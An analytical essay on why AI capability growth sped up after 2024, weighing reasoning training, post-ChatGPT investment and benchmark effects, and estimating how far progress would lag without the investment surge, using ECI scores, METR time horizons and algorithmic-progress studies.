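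Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the ECI, while the best other models have gained 6. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace. By June 2026 it was 18 points above an extension of the slower line, a lead of nearly three years. About three-quarters of that lead came from the steeper slope and the rest from the initial jump.

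The newest scores are higher still. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and in November Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The line for reasoning models would have reached 168 by then, and 174 is at the very top of its 90% prediction range. Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), but this probably has little effect on the comparison, because the score for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, differs by only about a point between the two sets of figures.

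### How much of the time-horizon speed-up is real

Time horizons exaggerate part of the change. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Fithian (2026) found this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by re-estimating the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so a small improvement can move a model's horizon through that range quickly.

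The best models passed through it in 2024. The table uses METR's estimates for four well-known models.

| From | To | Time horizon, minutes | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 | 830 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5 to 60 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 | 113 |

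METR's range for GPT-4o is 3 to 10 minutes, so the middle figure could be anywhere from 66 to 111 days. Still, the fastest growth seems to have come where Fithian's correction matters most, so METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024 probably overstates the underlying pace. Once models had passed the range where the correction matters most, their horizons doubled about every 113 days, which is still much faster than the long-run doubling time of 196 days.

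The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models came out worse and newer ones better. Errors in the measured human completion times affect the estimate less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts and small samples of people, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves changed much more.

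By spring 2026 the best models were finishing most of METR's tasks, and METR warned that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. This is almost the same pace as in 2025 and about 1.8 times the long-run pace, which agrees well with the ECI.

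### Three explanations

One possible cause of the faster gains is the money that ChatGPT attracted. Nvidia's sales began to climb in the second quarter of 2023, so after the usual delay the new chips should have started to produce better models in early or mid-2024. Another possible cause is the training method behind reasoning models, a form of *reinforcement learning* in which a model attempts many problems, a computer checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Finally, laboratories may have concentrated their training on the skills that benchmarks test, so that scores rose faster than general ability.

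| Explanation | When progress should speed up | Which models should gain | Where the gains should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-era money | Early or mid-2024, across the industry | Reasoning models and others | Most kinds of task |
| Reasoning training | From September 2024, as each laboratory adopts it | Reasoning models | Mainly tasks with checkable answers |
| Training aimed at benchmarks | Whenever laboratories change what they train for | Any | On benchmarks, much less in ordinary work |

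More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, new money may have paid for reasoning training, which is easiest to use on the mathematics and programming problems that fill the benchmarks.

### April or September 2024?

A change that came before o1 would favour money as the explanation, but an analyst can get a date before or after o1 from nearly the same data. Epoch AI's ECI analysis puts the change in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the early version of o1. Refitting METR's data thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, also gives a median date in late April 2024, with half of the dates between late February and early May. But Epoch AI's own fit to the time horizon puts the change in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%.

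We would also expect an early date if nothing had changed until September. These fits typically use a single line with a bend, and such a line can't jump. If capability jumps and then grows faster, the line has to bend before the jump to meet the later points. Epoch AI's two separate ECI lines show how large this effect can be. They are 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and the gap widens by almost 8 points a year, so they would cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A bend in April is therefore compatible with a method that first appeared in September.

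The scores of ordinary models are better evidence that something had changed earlier. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had scored 11 months before. A year later GPT-4.5, the last model that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning, scored 137.6, a gain of 11 points. So ordinary models were improving nearly as fast as reasoning models by then, although a single straight line through all of them shows an average gain of 6 points a year. GPT-4 was unusually good for its date, which makes progress in the first year look slower than it was, and its score is uncertain. Even if its true score was at the bottom of the 90% range, ordinary models gained about 6 points in the first year and 11 in the second.

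New investment could explain this, since it paid for experiments, data and staff as well as larger training runs. Early use of reinforcement learning could also explain some of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at programming that some observers suspected Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning to train it on problems with checkable answers. Both explanations are hard to rule out because the laboratories published little about how they trained these models.

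Larger training runs alone raised scores less than reasoning training did. GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had released, scored only 2 points above the line for ordinary models and 5 points below o1, whose full version had come out ten weeks earlier.

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek released an ordinary model, V3, on 26 December 2024 and a reasoning model built from it, R1, on 20 January 2025. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, so reasoning training added 6.6 points to much the same system, about as much as ordinary models had been gaining in a year. The gain varied a lot, however. Google's first reasoning model in the index scored only one point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash from the month before.

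The timing at individual laboratories also counts against money as the main cause. In a November 2026 note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) split the ECI record by developer and argued that the 2024 speed-up was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's best score rose only 3 points between March 2023 and August 2024, then o1-mini added more than 7 in five weeks. Anthropic's pace did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, according to nostalgebraist, who suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Both companies had plenty of new money in 2024, so money can't easily explain why one sped up a year after the other.

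Anthropic's case is a weak point in this argument. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points higher than its predecessor from four months earlier, but the company's steeper growth began only later that year. nostalgebraist's account depends on Anthropic having tried the method at a small scale and then at a much larger one, and outsiders don't know how much compute it used for either.

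### Do the gains extend beyond benchmarks?

The measures that sped up largely cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The overall score can also hide differences between fields. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics part of the ECI and 164 on software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software engineering. The 6-point gap between Astra's two scores is about five months of recent progress.

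Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

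Naam makes the broadest criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

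This is strong evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do in a real job. METR gives a similar warning about its own tasks, which are tidier than most paid work and need less background knowledge. But the speed-up could still be real, because AI's ability at real work may also have started improving faster, from a much lower level. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Finding out whether progress on real work changed pace in 2024 would require the same figures from 2023, when hardly anyone was giving AI such tasks.

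### How o1 spread

Whatever caused the first months of the speed-up, o1 was an important demonstration. It showed other developers that a model could improve by learning to reason at length, and they copied it much faster than they had copied GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Release date | Days after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.7 |
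| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January version) | Google | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.8 |

Within six months of o1-preview's release, three other companies had models that scored at least as well. After GPT-3, no published model even matched its training compute for 14 months. Some of these companies may have been working on reasoning before o1 came out, in which case OpenAI was only the first to announce it. But the difference is probably mainly due to cost. Matching GPT-3 meant paying for a very large training run, while a company could match o1 by further training a model it already had. In the first reasoning models, this added training probably took only about 1% as much compute as the original run.

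### New money or redirected money

Estimates from 2025 put the growth in compute for reasoning training at tenfold every three to five months, or between 250-fold and 10,000-fold a year. No company could increase its total compute that fast, but none had to, because reasoning training started at only 1% of the compute used for ordinary training. Raising it to 10% adds about 9% to the cost of training a model. Raising it to 100% doubles the cost, and the cost of the largest training runs had already been more than doubling in a normal year.

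Laboratories could therefore do most of the early scale-up by redirecting computing they already had or had ordered. Their existing budgets left room for a roughly hundredfold increase. Much of that computing came from the investment surge after ChatGPT, and o1 gave the laboratories a more productive way to use some of it.

If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every three to five months, a hundredfold overhang lasts six to ten months. An overhang that began with o1-preview would have ended between March and July 2025. In July, xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as the rest of its training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point by October, but they were getting close. Once a company reaches it, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by about 5.5, and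 each later one multiplies it by nearly ten.

Reasoning models cost more to run because they write much longer answers. In one early comparison, the answers were about 30 times as long, and the provider pays for that extra length every time someone uses the model. Redirected money could fund the method's early development, but offering it to hundreds of millions of people required new chips.

### The slowdown that did not come

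If the faster progress came from an overhang, it should have slowed once the overhang was gone, and by late 2025 several analysts expected a slowdown. One argument used OpenAI's charts, on which raising a mathematics score from 20% to 80% seemed to take either about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning or letting the model think 100 times as long. The early gains had taken little compute only because the method started at such a small scale.

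Some evidence already supported this view. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if laboratories greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. They did scale it up, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and he saw no very large jumps.

ECI scores allow a rough estimate of how large the slowdown should have been. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 scored 4.4 points higher. If every tenfold increase adds 4.4 points, a tenfold increase every three to five months would add 11 to 18 points a year, enough to explain the whole pace of 2025. Once reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as a laboratory's total computing, about fourfold a year, it would add fewer than 3 points a year. Adding the 6 points a year from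 ordinary models gives about 9, well below the recent 14. This calculation uses only one pair of models, and o3 may have had other advantages over o1.

For much of 2026, a mild slowdown seemed possible. The record rose at about 11 points a year between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and mid-August 2026, and no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score since early June. After GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out, the pace from December 2025 to November 2026 was about 21 points a year, compared with 15 from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro. Time horizons did not return to their old trend either. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached about twice that.

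The gain since 2024 was therefore more than a one-off catch-up. The argument about costs may still hold for a fixed method, because laboratories could have found more efficient ways to do reinforcement learning, and they also had more chips.

AI may also have begun to speed up its own development. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. nostalgebraist doubts this, because OpenAI's pace also doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's index of Anthropic models and found that the data fitted a particular pattern quite well: a jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, then growth 1.6 times as fast as before.

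These accounts lead to different expectations for 2027. If Anthropic was merely late to large-scale reinforcement learning, its progress should stay at the new pace. If its models are doing a growing share of the research, its pace should keep rising, and other laboratories with equally good models should speed up too.

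## How much capability the extra money bought

Money was probably one cause of the faster gains since 2024, along with reasoning training and perhaps AI's own help with research. One way to estimate its contribution is to break capability growth into its inputs, identify which depend on budgets, and calculate how far behind AI would be if budgets had grown more slowly. Most of this is arithmetic, but the last step requires assuming how fast budgets would have grown without the investment surge.

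### What made training runs larger

For any training run,

training compute = number of chips × running time × top speed of each chip × utilisation,

where utilisation is the fraction of their top speed that the chips actually reach. Epoch AI measured these factors for models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute at the time. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum.

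| Factor | Yearly growth | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 0.52 | 40% |
| Running time | 1.53-fold | 0.43 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 0.34 | 27% |

The table leaves out utilisation, for which Epoch AI had figures on only 22 models. Those figures suggest growth of about 1.1-fold a year and a share of around 7%. The three rates in the table multiply to 3.6-fold, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI found by measuring training compute directly, because each factor's data cover a somewhat different set of models. Among the five largest models at each date, the number of chips has a larger share, 48%.

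Using more chips or running them for longer adds chip-hours, which cost money. Chip-hours per run grew about 2.6-fold a year. Faster chips also cost more, so what a budget can buy depends on computing power per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates has risen 1.35-fold a year. By that estimate, cheaper computing power accounts for a little under a quarter of the growth in training compute, and larger budgets account for the rest. This implies that spending grew about 2.7-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold that Cottier and colleagues found from the cost of individual models.

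Over two years, a developer with a fixed budget would have increased its training compute about 1.8-fold, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about 17-fold.

Developers can't keep lengthening training runs for long. Once a run would take more than about nine months, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods. Epoch AI expects the largest language models to reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and developers didn't buy chips faster, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold, so that growth will soon depend more heavily on new investment.

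### How fast methods improved

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated this reduction from the published results of image-recognition networks on ImageNet. They fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year of publication, with the effect of the year representing better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. This is about a 2.5-fold reduction each year.

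An earlier OpenAI study measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet and found that it halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the result depends on the performance target. Old networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes new methods look unimportant, but they may never reach a hard one. Changing the target could change the estimated pace about tenfold.

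Erdil and Besiroglu used *Shapley values* to divide the gains between methods and compute. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a program makes 40 mistakes. Better methods alone would cut this to 25, more compute alone to 30, and both together to 10. Methods remove 15 mistakes if added first and 20 if added second, so they get credit for 17.5 of the 30 mistakes removed. Compute gets credit for the other 12.5, or about 42%.

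An input's Shapley share differs from the amount that would be lost without that input. In the example, a developer with the new methods but not the extra compute would make 25 mistakes instead of 10, so half the total gain would disappear. Growth accounting divides up the progress that happened, so finding what would have happened with less money takes a separate calculation.

Between AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet-50, a version of Microsoft's 2015 network, better methods account for 65% of the gain in accuracy and more compute for 35%. This fits the evidence that teams in the later ImageNet contests benefited from a published design they could copy cheaply. From AlexNet to Google's later large vision models, methods and compute contributed about equally.

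Compute mattered more for language. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law for a model's prediction error *L*,

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text and *E* is the error that no model can remove. They then let the effective values of *N* and *D* grow a little each year even if the actual values stayed the same. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is 2.8-fold a year. Compute accounted for 60–95% of the gains, and for more than 90% of those between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

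If an investment surge also speeds up the discovery of better methods, the pace of discovery should change after a demonstration. Ho and colleagues compared the pace before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol the year before, but Google also published the transformer in 2017. The researchers warn that their test could easily miss a smaller change.

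The main estimate may be far too high. Developers with good methods also tend to have a lot of data, so it is hard to tell which improved a model. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, compares the language study with experiments in which methods stayed fixed. Extra data helped much more in the experiments than in the study, which suggests that the study's estimate of gains from better methods included gains from more data. Whitfill's rough correction divides the growth rate by nine, which would reduce threefold annual growth to about 13% a year.

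Other evidence suggests that methods have improved faster than threefold a year. Anson Ho, who led the language study, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that Whitfill's objection may be devastating. But his best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. Its main method gave a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range almost as wide. Reasoning training alone seems to have improved results on some benchmarks by as much as using about ten times the compute would have.

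Several well-known estimates agree on threefold to fourfold a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

If methods improved tenfold a year, they improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models have fairly similar designs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Some methods save more compute the larger the model is, so a developer that uses the same method in ever larger runs seems to improve its methods every year.

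Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) with an old method and *C*^(−*b*) with a new one, where *C* is training compute and *b* is larger than *a*. To match a new model trained with compute *C*, the old method needs compute proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a*). The saving is therefore proportional to

*C*^(*b*/*a* − 1).

If *b* is 1.5 times *a*, the saving grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute gets ten times the saving without any new idea.

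Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks with old and new components to measure how much compute the new ones saved. At small scale, a modern transformer matched an LSTM, an older kind of language network, with 7.9 times less compute. Multiplying the savings from each separate change would have predicted 21.7 times less. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute and helped about equally at every size tested. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77-fold for the largest models of 2017 and 352-fold at 2023 scale. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text added another factor of 3.7 by 2023.

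Together, these methods could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The earlier language study implied a 22,000-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better rule make up 88% of the methods' total, and both save more at larger scale. For someone training a tiny model, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did.

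These results depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model had 29 million weights, and Gundlach and colleagues projected their LSTM results to runs more than 100,000 times larger. They also did not test better data or reinforcement learning.

In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how much more slowly methods would have improved without so many new data centres. Using figures from the same line of work, though with a larger total gain, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Methods would then have improved about 1.9-fold a year instead of about 3.3-fold. Even the slower rate comes mostly from the transformer, which Google published before GPT-3 or ChatGPT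 could attract investment.

Money can also improve models through data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of published designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Compared with the oldest versions, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think careful data selection may help large models less, because they have more room for mediocre text, and that better designs may matter mainly because they make very large runs possible.

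Ho wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning. This part of an investment surge doesn't show up in training compute, which may help explain why models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

### When better methods depend on compute

Developers also need compute to discover better methods, since they have to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this into a model of METR's time horizon. Let *C* be the compute used for training, *E* the compute used for experiments, and *A* the factor by which better methods multiply the value of training compute. The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, *AC*, and the model ends up with

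*Y* proportional to (*AC*)^*γ*.

Methods improve at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *k* *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*,

where *k*, *β* and *λ* are positive constants. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of methods, *k* *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it because the easiest ideas are gone.

If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate *g*, the growth of methods also becomes steady. When methods improve too slowly, *E*^*λ* outgrows *A*^*β* and progress speeds up. When they improve too quickly, the reverse happens. Progress settles where the two grow equally fast, which means methods grow at the rate (*λ*/*β*)*g*. If training compute also grows at rate *g*, the growth rate of the time horizon is

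*γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*)*g*.

Everything except *g* is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth a year, because two years of doubling equal one year of quadrupling. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at 0.454 and use 0.95 for *λ*/*β*. With these values, each doubling of a laboratory's compute for both purposes eventually multiplies its time horizon by about 1.85.

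The result depends on compute being the only input that limits research, and on training and experiments keeping the same shares of total compute. It also leaves out the delay before methods adjust to a new growth rate, which Whitfill and colleagues expect to be a matter of months.

One part of the model was tested on two families of open language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ greatly in training compute but use much the same methods. Within each family, time horizons rose with compute roughly as the formula requires, though less steeply among the largest models. If this levelling-off is real, slower compute growth would delay future systems by more than the basic model implies. The test is evidence only that larger models do better with fixed methods, so it can't establish that more experiments lead to better methods.

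The model also assumes that time horizons and compute had both been growing at constant rates. Horizons have since grown nearly twice as fast as their long-run pace, without a matching change in the largest training runs. The model's forecast dates are therefore less useful than the relationship between compute and research. For example, it forecasts one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 if OpenAI's compute growth slows as planned.

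### Can researchers or AI replace the compute?

A laboratory short of chips could hire more researchers to choose better experiments. In a version of the model that includes staff, Whitfill and colleagues give researchers twice as much weight as experimental compute and let staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training still needs compute and staff numbers grow more slowly than compute. Without an investment surge, laboratories would probably also hire fewer people, which would bring the result back towards 50%.

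That version assumes that researchers can replace compute to a fixed, moderate degree. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. When σ is close to zero, extra researchers are almost useless without extra compute, but when it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI laboratories with two models. In the basic model, compute and researchers replace each other easily, but σ was about zero in the model that accounted for useful experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models. They had too little data on wages and research compute to tell which model is right.

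The difference would matter much more if AI systems did research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI can do all of this research, methods might improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Better methods would let each experiment use less compute, so the same chips could run more experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for large experiments one of the strongest objections to this idea. Researchers have not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still lists the need for experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and leaves it out of its model.

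AI already helps researchers, but it is unclear how much. METR (2026) cites two reports in which staff estimated that AI made them about two or four times as productive, and both reports urge caution about these numbers. If researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, a fourfold gain in their output may not make methods improve four times as fast. A report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that millions of automated researchers would have to divide up their work and combine the results.

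The objection is therefore serious for forecasts of the next few years, but it is weaker for the surge after ChatGPT because AI could do little research by itself in 2023 and 2024. Even when AI replaces some human work, progress still depends on investment, because automated researchers run on chips and a laboratory that had missed out on a surge could run fewer of them.

### A worked counterfactual

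If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year with an investment surge, which is close to the recent trend, and threefold a year without one, a rate invented for this example, then after two years the largest training run is about 20 times its original size with the surge and 9 times without it. The surge therefore makes the largest run 2.25 times as big as it would otherwise have been.

How far AI would fall behind without the surge depends on how methods improve. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year with the surge and threefold without it, or by ln 4.5 = 1.50 and ln 3 = 1.10 a year on a logarithmic scale. If progress in methods depends on compute, as in the time-horizon model, effective compute grows 1.95 times as fast as training compute on that scale. If methods improve threefold a year regardless of compute, they add ln 3 = 1.10 to yearly growth with or without the surge.

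| | Methods depend on compute | Methods improve threefold regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth with the surge, logarithm | 1.95 × 1.50 = 2.93 | 1.50 + 1.10 = 2.60 |
| Yearly growth without it, logarithm | 1.95 × 1.10 = 2.14 | 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20 |
| Total without it after two years | 4.28 | 4.39 |
| Time needed to get that far with the surge | 17.5 months | 20.3 months |
| Lag after two years | 6.5 months | 3.7 months |

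Without the surge, AI would be about six and a half months behind in the first case and about four months behind in the second. With *γ* at 0.454, the surge makes the best model's time horizon about twice as long in the first case and 45% longer in the second.

A lag of 6.5 months means that, at the end of the two years, AI without the surge is as good as AI with the surge was 6.5 months earlier. Catching up at the slower pace would take longer, nearly nine months in the first case and four and a half in the second. All these figures describe a whole two-year surge, so they aren't directly comparable with Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of a few weeks for ChatGPT alone.

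The factor of 1.95 does not affect the lag in the first column, because it speeds up both histories equally. The lag would also be 6.5 months if methods did not improve at all. So if most apparent progress in methods comes from using the transformer at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the higher figure is better, even if compute does not help researchers discover new ideas.

Most changes to the inputs move the results by only a few months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Using that rate for the surge raises the two lags to 7.6 and 4.5 months, while fourfold growth lowers them to 5.0 and 2.8. If methods improve on their own at Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year instead of threefold, the lag in the second column is 5.0 months. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, it is 2.6 months. The version with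 researchers gives 5.6 months.

The assumed growth without the surge makes much more difference.

| Compute growth per year without the surge | What could produce it | Lag if methods depend on compute, months | Lag if methods improve threefold regardless, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | A frozen budget and cheaper chips | 19 | 11 |
| 1.73-fold | Cheaper chips and budgets growing 28% a year, as the large cloud companies' capex did in 2020–2022 | 15 | 9 |
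| 3-fold | The rate assumed above | 6.5 | 4 |
| 4-fold | Roughly the trend from before ChatGPT | 2 | 1 |

### The missing growth rate

We can't determine which row is right from growth accounting, which only divides the growth in compute that actually occurred into contributions from chips, running time and speed. Even if larger budgets paid for three-quarters of that growth, we wouldn't know how much of the money companies would have spent if the public had never seen ChatGPT. Better data on chips or algorithms wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about what companies would have decided.

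The top row is too pessimistic for the period after ChatGPT, since OpenAI and Google could probably have paid for larger runs without the surge. The bottom row assumes companies would have kept raising their training budgets about as fast as before, even though each increase was costing more. Earlier evidence from company plans makes this plausible for a year or two, but less so for later runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

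Companies could also have protected their largest runs by moving compute from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes a tenth of a laboratory's research compute. On that assumption, a laboratory without the surge in the worked example could close the whole 2.25-fold gap in its largest run by raising that share to 22.5%, which would cut its experiments by only 14%. The lag would disappear if methods improved regardless of the cut. If they depended on experiments, it would still be up to about four months, because the laboratory would have far less compute for research than with the surge. Investment could therefore have a real effect on later models even if the trend in the largest training runs did not change.

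The larger run itself costs little compared with the whole surge. If the leading run costs $500 million with the surge, the smaller run without it would cost about $220 million at the same prices. The extra $280 million is well under 1% of what the large cloud companies spent on capital equipment in 2025. Laboratories also need several times as much for experiments, data and staff, but most of the surge paid for other things. Dividing the industry's total spending by the months gained therefore doesn't give the price of faster progress.

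## Whether forecasters saw the surges coming

Growth accounting can't show how much companies would have spent on AI if ChatGPT had never come out, but forecasts from before its release might. If companies spent far more than well-informed people had expected, the difference could measure the surge. This works only if the same people were good at predicting AI when nothing unusual happened, and mostly they weren't.

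### A tournament that closed a month before ChatGPT

The best test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier prediction contests, and 89 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity. They argued in teams, and the organisers encouraged both accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Participants could change their forecasts until 31 October, 30 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

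One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), which the institute co-wrote, reports the answers.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast for the end of 2024 | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth from 2024 to 2050, low to high end of the forecasts | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
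| Number who answered | 31 or 32 | 14 to 19 |

About a third of these experts worked in fields other than AI or existential risk in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reviews the questions with known answers, gives no outcome for this one. But Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, cost an estimated $191 million to train. A year before the deadline, the largest run had already cost 5.5 times the superforecasters' median and 3.2 times the experts'. The forecasts were probably even further off, because the question also covered unreleased models, and OpenAI presumably did most of the training for GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, in 2024 before releasing it in February 2025.

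The long-range forecasts did much worse. The superforecasters' median forecasts rose from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050, doubling only every 8.4 years. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, already above the forecast for 2050.

A median forecast can reasonably leave out a surge that has less than an even chance, but the high end of the forecast should include it. For each date, the superforecasters gave a 95th percentile, which they thought spending had only a 5% chance of exceeding. Even those figures grew by just 11% a year after 2024, although the cost of the largest runs had recently been more than doubling every year.

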